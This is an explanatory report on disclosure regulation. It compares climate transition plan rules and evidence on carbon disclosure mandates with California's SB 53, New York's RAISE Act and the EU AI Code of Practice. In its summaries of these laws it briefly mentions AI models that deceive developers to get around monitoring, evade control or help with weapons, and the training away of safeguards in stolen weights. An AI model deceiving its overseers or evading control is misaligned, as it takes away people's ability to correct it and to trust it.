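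*Decoding corporate climate transition plans*, a comparison of 14 frameworks, found that they increasingly expect companies to link their emission cuts to business planning, finance and governance. It sorted the frameworks' requests into 38 sub-components. A company can cover most of these in general terms without stating how much it will spend and when.

In EFRAG's 2025 sample, 57% of companies for which cutting emissions is a material topic said that both their near-term and long-term targets were compatible with 1.5°C. Since 69% reported a transition plan, at least one in six companies with a plan did not claim this. The companies assessed their own targets, and their claims may not be comparable. EFRAG found that they hardly ever referred to the sector pathways that the European Commission had commissioned, and mostly used scenarios from bodies such as the International Energy Agency.

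These reviews and the CDP figures that the British government cited mostly show whether a company has covered a topic. Judging credibility would mean working out whether Tarrant's capture plant is technically sound, whether £450 million is enough to build it, and whether the pipeline is likely to be built. Engineers would need a good deal of time to do this for each company, and a system that checks 905 reports against 18 questions can't replace them.

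### What happened when companies had to report their emissions

A company that publishes a plan may cut its emissions faster than one that does not, but this alone says little about the effect of publishing. Companies that already intend to cut emissions are more likely to write plans. To get around this problem, economists look for a law that applied to some companies and not to similar ones, and compare how the two groups changed:

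effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose that emissions in the comparison group fall from 100 to 90 after the law takes effect, and emissions in the affected group fall from 100 to 83. The affected companies emit about 8% less than if they had followed the comparison group. The method works only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

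*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a 2013 British rule that made UK-incorporated listed companies disclose their total Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) studied an American programme that makes large industrial facilities report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published the data in January 2012.

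| | Downar and colleagues | Tomar |
|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 24 British listed companies | American industrial facilities |
| Comparison group | 104 listed companies in other EU countries | Canadian facilities, which had disclosed since 2004 |
| Were the data new to the public? | No, but they were scattered across a register | Mostly yes |
| Emissions compared with the other group | About 8% lower | 7.9% lower |

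The British result is surprising because the emissions numbers were already public. Each factory covered by the EU's carbon market had long reported its verified emissions to a public register, and more than two-thirds of the affected companies had also been giving emissions data to CDP voluntarily. But an outsider who wanted a company's total from the register had to find out which factories it owned and add up their emissions. The new rule required companies to publish one total in a report that the board had to approve and the auditor had to review.

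Downar and colleagues used the register to measure emissions from 2009 to 2018 in the same way before and after the rule. They left out plants that had closed, and also power plants, because Britain began charging those an extra carbon levy in 2013. They found no significant change in the companies' gross margins, so the cuts do not seem to have done serious financial harm. Companies with many plants, more emissions abroad or activities in several sectors cut their emissions less than simpler companies did.

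The main weakness is that all 24 affected companies came from one country. Downar and colleagues controlled for national output, producer prices and industry trends, but other changes affecting British industry after 2013, including the 2016 vote to leave the EU, could still have influenced the result. The British rule also introduced other environmental disclosures at the same time. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since a 2020 draft of the paper estimated it at 14–18%, about twice the published figure.

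Two other studies of the same rule also found cuts in emissions. Jouvenot and Krueger, in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, attributed the cuts to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. They also found that stock returns were unusually good for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and unusually poor for those that disclosed high emissions. Grewal (2021), as summarised by Downar and colleagues, studied companies that already reported to CDP and found larger cuts among those with higher initial emissions. Their agreement is reassuring because the three studies used different data, but they all examined one rule in one country, so the same outside event could have distorted all three results.

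Tomar's American study is therefore the more useful check. It found a similar effect in another country, with a different comparison group. It also helps to explain how disclosure works. The American facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, two years before the public could see the figures. Tomar found that emissions fell after publication, but found no significant fall while the facilities only measured them and reported privately to the agency. To test the effect of private reporting, he had to estimate the facilities' earlier emissions.

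His explanation is that managers compared their own plants with their competitors'. The data were detailed enough for this, often down to a single boiler or furnace. Several findings fit the explanation:

- After publication, the spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31%.
- A facility's carbon intensity relative to its peers predicted how much it later cut, but only when Tomar calculated it from data that managers could have seen at the time.
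- The cuts were larger at companies that often looked up their competitors' financial filings.

Facilities also cut emissions more if their senators favoured climate action, which suggests that managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. In a blog post about a proposed American rule on climate disclosure to investors, Tomar (2023) argued that the rule could still reduce emissions in a different way, since other research had found signs of investor scrutiny.

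If fear of legislation drove part of the American effect, disclosure may do less when companies expect governments to loosen their rules, as the EU has done since 2025. The American program had an effect even though the prospects for a national carbon price had faded before the data came out, but companies might still have feared that the idea would return.

An 8% reduction in emissions is worth having from a rule that does not require any cuts. Tarrant emits 10 Mt a year, so its reduction would be 0.8 Mt, a little over a quarter of the 3 Mt it promises in its plan. The rest would have to come from carbon prices, other regulation or voluntary cuts by Tarrant.

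### Why these results may not apply to plans

Emissions are unusually easy to compare. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every cement works, and an independent verifier can check the fuel records. Downar and colleagues call emissions a relative exception among the social and environmental matters companies report on, many of which have no agreed measure. They cite a survey by Hombach and Sellhorn (2019) of the conditions a reporting rule needs to change behaviour, which include a precise standard, a requirement to comply, information that matters to a company's value, and managers who are able and willing to improve the result.

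Plans meet some of these conditions. Investors care whether Tarrant will have to spend £450 million on a capture plant, and Tarrant's managers can decide to spend it. But the standards for plans are much less precise. Osgood Cement can see from a rival's emissions data that its own kiln burns too much fuel per tonne, but it would learn far less from reading that the rival intends to "work with partners on infrastructure".

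Rules that require emissions figures also reward different behaviour from rules that require plans. To report lower emissions, a company has to emit less, perhaps by copying a competitor's cleaner kiln, or move the emissions elsewhere, for example by buying electricity instead of generating it. It can make its plan look better by rewriting it or copying a competitor's wording, neither of which reduces emissions. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) cites recent evidence that companies' sustainability disclosures often imitate those of their peers instead of reflecting their own performance.

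Transition plans may still be useful. They contain some hard numbers, such as committed spending and locked-in emissions, which competitors and investors could compare much as they compare reported emissions. A plan can also influence decisions that a report of last year's emissions cannot, such as whether to build a kiln that will run until 2055. These are good reasons to expect disclosure to have an effect, but nobody has measured one yet.

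### Could disclosure rules make plans worse?

One concern is that companies will disclose less once their disclosures are subject to law. Großkopf, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from the DAX40*, compared the 2024 and 2025 sustainability statements of 34 of Germany's largest listed companies. The 2024 statements, the first in which the companies applied the EU's standards, were 30% longer than the previous year's. The 2025 statements were about 5% shorter by word count, though this change was not statistically significant. The longest statements shrank the most, and environmental text grew slightly.

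The companies also repeated fewer sentences and used more tables and numbers, and more of them corrected or recalculated earlier figures, especially for emissions. None of this suggests that they began disclosing less. But word counts are a crude measure of candour, because Tarrant could delete the sentence about its pipeline while adding a page on solar panels. Großkopf and colleagues also counted all environmental text together, so their figures cannot show what happened to transition plans.

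Companies might instead keep writing plans but make their targets vaguer or less ambitious. In a commentary for the London School of Economics, Jackson, Rose and van Asselt write that companies already emphasise long-term targets and give little information on short-term actions or capital spending. The plans they describe are mainly voluntary, so legal duties cannot be the main cause of this vagueness. They expect a mandate to make plans more consistent and easier to compare.

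Numerical climate targets also remain common under the EU's standards. In EFRAG's 2025 sample, 97% of manufacturers had one. This is reasonable evidence that companies won't retreat into vague wording, but it doesn't show whether they will promise less. If Tarrant's lawyers persuaded it to replace a 30% target with a 20% one before its first report, the new target would be less ambitious but just as precise. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the targets that companies set before and after a mandate with those of similar companies elsewhere.

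Jackson and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that a rule without a duty to implement plans becomes a tick-box exercise. They would apply such a duty first to large companies in high-emitting sectors and require credible steps towards the plan, not guaranteed results. That might make it harder for companies to publish a plan and ignore it, but it would also give them more reason to promise little.

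Long reports can make specific information hard to find. The average statement in EFRAG's 2025 sample ran to 95 pages, about a third of the annual report, and only 6% of companies provided an executive summary. Statements from companies in both years' samples did get slightly shorter, from 108 pages to 103.

Companies might lower their emissions figures by closing plants or moving production abroad. Tomar tested this for the American programme and found that facilities had not simply produced less or moved their activity overseas. Their owners had increased capital spending, which suggests they had invested in cleaner equipment. Downar and colleagues had no data on factories outside Europe, so they could not rule out that the British companies had moved production there.

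### What nobody has been able to test

The first reports under the EU's standards came out in 2025, so companies have published only two rounds. Downar and colleagues followed emissions for about five years after the British rule, so a similar study of the EU's standards will not be possible until around 2030. It will also take until 2031 to learn whether Tarrant and companies like it reached their 2030 targets.

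Even then, it will be hard to isolate the effect of the plans. Companies that report on a plan under ESRS E1 also report their emissions and climate risks, among other things. If their emissions fall faster than those of similar companies outside the EU, the cause could be emissions reporting alone, as in the British and American studies. A clean test would compare two groups of companies that both report emissions, where only one group must also disclose a plan.

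The researchers who ran the German study are also running a pre-registered study, with a method fixed in advance, of about 1,000 EU companies and comparable ones elsewhere. It tracks changes in disclosure, so it may show whether the rules improved reports, but not whether they cut emissions.

The EU's cuts to its own rules could provide another test. In a few years, researchers could compare companies just below the new size thresholds, which no longer have to report, with those just above, which must. For cement makers and other heavy industry, the EU's carbon market would still supply verified emissions for both groups. But the smaller companies are exempt from the whole report, including the emissions figures, so researchers would again learn little about the effect of plans alone.

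## California SB 53: write a framework, publish it and follow it

California has given AI developers the kind of implementation duty that the EU repealed for climate plans. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It was the first American state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

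Much of the act turns existing promises into law. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, presents the bill as a way to codify voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired one of the committees that examined the bill, on its basis: developers define their own safety protocols, make them public, "and then they will have to follow them".

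### Which developers and which risks

Whether SB 53 covers an AI model depends on how many arithmetic operations were used to train it. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the act covers the model even though neither round of training would have been enough by itself.

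A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much computing power. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Merrow, with $900 million, qualifies. When the bill passed, San Francisco Public Press identified five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

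Neither threshold measures danger directly. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train a more capable model than Merrow's and still not need a framework. More efficient training may also let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations. The California Department of Technology must therefore advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

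The act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
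- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious harms. If a criminal directs Merrow's model through every stage of an attack on a power grid, the attack has human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count either, because no single incident would be large enough. The act also excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share value.

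### The ten topics

SB 53 calls the required document a "frontier AI framework". Like the climate standards, it gives the document a prescribed structure.

| Topic | What the developer has to describe |
|---|---|
| Standards | How it builds national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework |
| Thresholds | How it decides and tests whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk |
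| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to the test results |
| Decisions to deploy | How it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards |
| Updates | When it revises the framework, and how much a model must change before it needs a new public report |
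| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, from theft and tampering |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Governance | How it makes sure that the company carries out these procedures |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight |

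A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the final vote, interprets this as a duty to explain "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage the risks. On that reading, Merrow could cover third parties by writing that it does not use any. It probably could not do this for all ten topics, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a document that only listed what Merrow does not do would contain no protocols.

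Merrow also cannot skip a topic on the ground that investors would not care about it, which Tarrant Cement could do under IFRS S2. The act has no general materiality test for the framework's contents. It uses the word "material" for changes to a framework and for false statements, but does not specify whose decisions the information has to affect.

### From writing the framework to following it

Merrow promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will spend four weeks testing each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. If a model fails, Merrow will not release it until Merrow has added safeguards and the model has passed a second test. SB 53 did not require Merrow to make either promise, but once they are in the framework, Merrow has to implement and comply with them. If a rival launches a better model and Merrow responds by releasing its own after only two weeks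 of tests, Merrow has broken the law, even if the model proves harmless.

The EU's Article 22 required only best efforts, but SB 53 contains no such allowance for a developer that fails to follow its framework. If the laboratory goes bankrupt in the second week and Merrow releases the model anyway, Merrow has breached its framework, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the breach is. Merrow could instead find another laboratory and release the model later.

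Merrow could also change its framework. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but it may revise it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Merrow could therefore shorten the test from four weeks to two and release the model the next day. It would have to give a reason, but the act does not require a good reason or anyone's approval. The public might have only the old version for up to 30 days. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but the act does not settle this.

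This makes the implementation duty weaker than it first appears. Merrow can't quietly ignore its framework, but it can still lower its standards if it does so openly. The duty still has some value, because Merrow must explain itself in public when its competitors and critics are watching.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and other steps it took under its framework. Merrow would have to summarise the laboratory's findings but would not have to publish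 the laboratory's report. Developers can put all this in a system card, a document that many already publish with a new model.

A model that only Merrow's own staff use does not need a transparency report, because the act counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. Instead, Merrow must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Merrow chooses and reports to the office. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

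The word "any" creates the same kind of gap as it does in IFRS S2. If Merrow never assesses the risk from internal use, it has nothing to summarise. However, its framework has to describe how it assesses this risk, so if Merrow commits in the framework to an assessment every quarter and skips one, it breaches the framework.

### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. These bans are not limited to the documents the act requires, so they could also cover a press release or an interview.

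The bans exempt statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. This test is stricter than the English one for listed companies' reports, which requires only an honest belief. Suppose Merrow's head of safety sincerely announces that the laboratory has finished its four weeks of tests, when it stopped after two. If she never asked the laboratory, a court might find her statement unreasonable despite her good faith.

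The exemption covers only statements. If she did check and the laboratory misled her, her announcement would probably be exempt, but Merrow's release of the model without completing the tests would not be.

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. San Francisco Public Press points out that the act does not give the government authority to review the redactions. Wiener's previous bill would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted documents. Merrow could therefore redact the score at which a model fails its test, cite public safety, and leave readers unable to tell whether the threshold is strict.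 The attorney general could presumably ask for the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

### Incidents and employees who report problems

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The act recognises four kinds:

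- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

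Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone comes to harm. If thieves copied the weights of Merrow's best model, Merrow would not have to report the theft under this act unless somebody got hurt. This is a serious gap, because a report made after an injury comes too late to help prevent it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away.

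From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

The state will often rely on employees to report that a developer has broken its framework. Perhaps nobody outside Merrow and the laboratory knows that the tests stopped after two weeks. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they may take it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

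If Merrow dismisses an engineer who reports the shortened tests, she can sue, but she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. Merrow then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection is strong but covers few people. It does not extend to contractors, and an engineer in another team who notices the problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* takes a much harsher view.

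### What a breach costs

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. If Merrow cuts its tests short and then lies about it, it commits at least two violations, and the penalties for those two could total up to $2 million.

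That is about 0.2% of Merrow's revenue. Under Article 22, Merrow's maximum fine would have been at least $45 million, or 5% of its turnover. The SB 53 penalty alone is unlikely to deter a large developer from a profitable release, but a public finding that the company broke its safety promises could cost it more in lost business.

San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. This is a little misleading, because the act penalises failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, rather than causing deaths. Victims would have to sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place. A framework might help them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that courts could use published safety policies to judge what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

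The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't.

### What the act leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, require any particular safeguard or establish a minimum level of safety. It allows a developer to release a model that fails the developer's own tests, unless the developer's framework forbids it. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. A signatory that leaves this promise out of its framework breaks its Seoul commitment without violating California law.

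Merrow writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each model for four weeks. A competitor writes that it will "conduct external testing where appropriate". Both frameworks cover third-party testing, but Merrow breaks the law if the testing stops after two weeks, while the competitor could do no external testing and argue that none was appropriate.

The act thus gives developers a legal reason to be vague, just as a duty to carry out its plan would give Calder Cement a reason to promise a smaller cut in emissions. The usual remedy is a benchmark, which SB 53 lacks. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards and best practices, but not to meet any specific standard. Public opinion, customers and competitors may still push developers to be specific, as they did before the act.

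### What the bill lost on its way

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much closer to conventional safety regulation. It would have applied to models that used a similar amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm, and use a third-party auditor. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, an external though vague benchmark. Penalties for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

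Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academic and policy experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener expanded SB 53 the following month to put some of its recommendations into law. The new bill also focused on the largest models, so Newsom's stated objection applied to it almost as well, but it required far less of their developers.

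In July a committee added yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September, then removed the audits and weakened much of the rest of the bill.

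| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
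| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Only employees with certain safety duties |
| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless reasonable and in good faith |

The September amendments made the bill stricter in at least one way: they lowered the threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk from 100 victims to 50.

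According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and several other business groups would support it only with amendments. Anthropic was the only large developer to back it publicly. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in discussions about the changes. Two weeks later, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his office would not say who had asked for particular edits.

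Nobody has publicly explained why the audits were dropped. The shortage of auditors justified delaying them until 2030, but not abandoning them. The sponsors may have given them up to avoid a second veto, which would have been a reasonable trade, but this is a guess. The loss was large because, without audits, enforcement became, as Transformer put it, more "trust" than "verify", and would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company speaking up.

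### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifications they need and when they can lose the designation. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The text (available in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. Developers have a modest reason to do so, because if somebody sues them over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

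*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's statement on his bill, SB 813, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That is accurate if "framework" means a system for recognising assessors, but the law does not guarantee that they will have anything to assess.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work or assigning someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An auditor's report must state whether the company followed the internal safety protocols covered by the audit, and what the auditor could not check.

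In an audit of this kind, the auditor could compare Merrow's framework with its records and find that the tests stopped after two weeks. But Merrow would have to commission the audit, and the law requires the auditor to give the report only to Merrow. A company that suspects it has broken its framework has little reason to pay for an audit.

Still, the two laws address the lack of qualified auditors that led legislators to delay mandatory audits. By 2029 California should have a register of auditors, rules on their independence and perhaps some agreed methods. The legislature could then no longer cite that lack as a reason not to restore the audits it removed from SB 53.

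### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It has the same thresholds and the same ten topics, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which may make vague answers riskier. It also gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations (New York State Senate, *A. 9449*). A new office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, will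 administer the act. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with this office, listing its owners and contacts. Like California, New York does not require independent audits or set a minimum level of safety.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override both states' acts, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. No such federal law existed by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts at pre-emption over the previous year as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.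 The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

States may weaken their AI laws without being overruled. Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original by xAI and the US Justice Department.

Congress is a more serious threat to SB 53. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53. A bar on new auditing duties could also stop California from requiring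 developers to use the auditors it is about to register.

In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which may help her version. If it passed, someone would have to decide whether SB 53 protects people more than the federal act does, which could be difficult because so much of the protection depends on what each developer has chosen to promise.

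## The EU Code of Practice: a framework shown to a regulator

A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must show its whole safety framework to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. It must also give the office a report on each advanced model it releases, though the public may see much less than the office does. California's SB 53 does not require developers to send the state the unredacted text of their frameworks.

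### From the AI Act to the Code

The binding law is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 55 places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. As enacted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. It would therefore cover Merrow, the invented developer with revenue of $900 million, even if Merrow had no revenue.

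The four short duties do not specify how much testing Merrow must do, so the Code adds detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission released it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) deals with systemic risk.

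Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still demonstrate compliance with the act "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Instead of signing, Merrow could write its own account of how it meets the four duties and defend it to the AI Office. Reuters reported that only signatories would get the Code's legal certainty, but that certainty is limited because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Merrow could keep every commitment and still, in principle, be in breach of the act.

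Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it follows the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Wikipedia also lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. All of these companies must still comply with the AI Act for models they offer in the EU.

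### What goes into the framework

A signatory commits to writing a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. The Code therefore combines an adoption duty with an implementation duty, as SB 53 does. Samwald and colleagues give the document a prescribed structure, which covers:

- the company's processes for assessing and reducing risks, in general terms
- the points in a model's development at which the company will run quick extra tests
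- the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, with reasons
- the safeguards a model will need at each level of risk
- estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and how
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work
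- how the company will update the framework

The estimates are an unusual requirement. Merrow might write that it expects to reach its next level of biological risk between March and December 2027, and it would have to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be wrong, but it gives the AI Office some warning.

The Code distinguishes between responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the whole system is adequate. One way to meet this commitment is to assign the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Merrow's head of product, who wants to release a model before a rival does, would then not be the one checking whether it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting these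 provisions, describes the definition of the four roles as the part most in need of clarification and provides a checklist for it.

The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so Merrow can't rely on tests that the rest of the field has abandoned as useless. But the industry largely sets this standard. Under the Code, best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art should be at least as good. If every developer cut its testing from four weeks to two, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that two weeks was too short.

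### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the steps.

Merrow compiles its own list of risks, but the list must include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Merrow must include biological weapons, for example, even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

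For each risk, Merrow then gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The tests must include open-ended ones for unexpected behaviour, because a fixed list of questions only finds problems that somebody anticipated.

Merrow divides each risk into tiers to decide whether it is acceptable. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Merrow must explain how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards.

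Suppose Merrow gives people with no scientific training a harmless laboratory-planning exercise and counts how many complete it with the model's help. Tier 2 starts at 40%. With the new model, 34% succeed. Merrow adds a margin of 10 percentage points and treats the result as 44%, so the model falls in Tier 2 and needs stronger safeguards before release. With a margin of 5 points, the result would be 39% and the model would stay in Tier 1.

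The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. It also doesn't specify where Tier 2 must start, so Merrow could have set the threshold at 80%. A tier starting there would still be measurable and not yet reached, so Merrow would only have to justify the choice in writing, and the AI Office can read and challenge that justification. The developer has nearly as much freedom as under SB 53, but has to defend its choices to a regulator.

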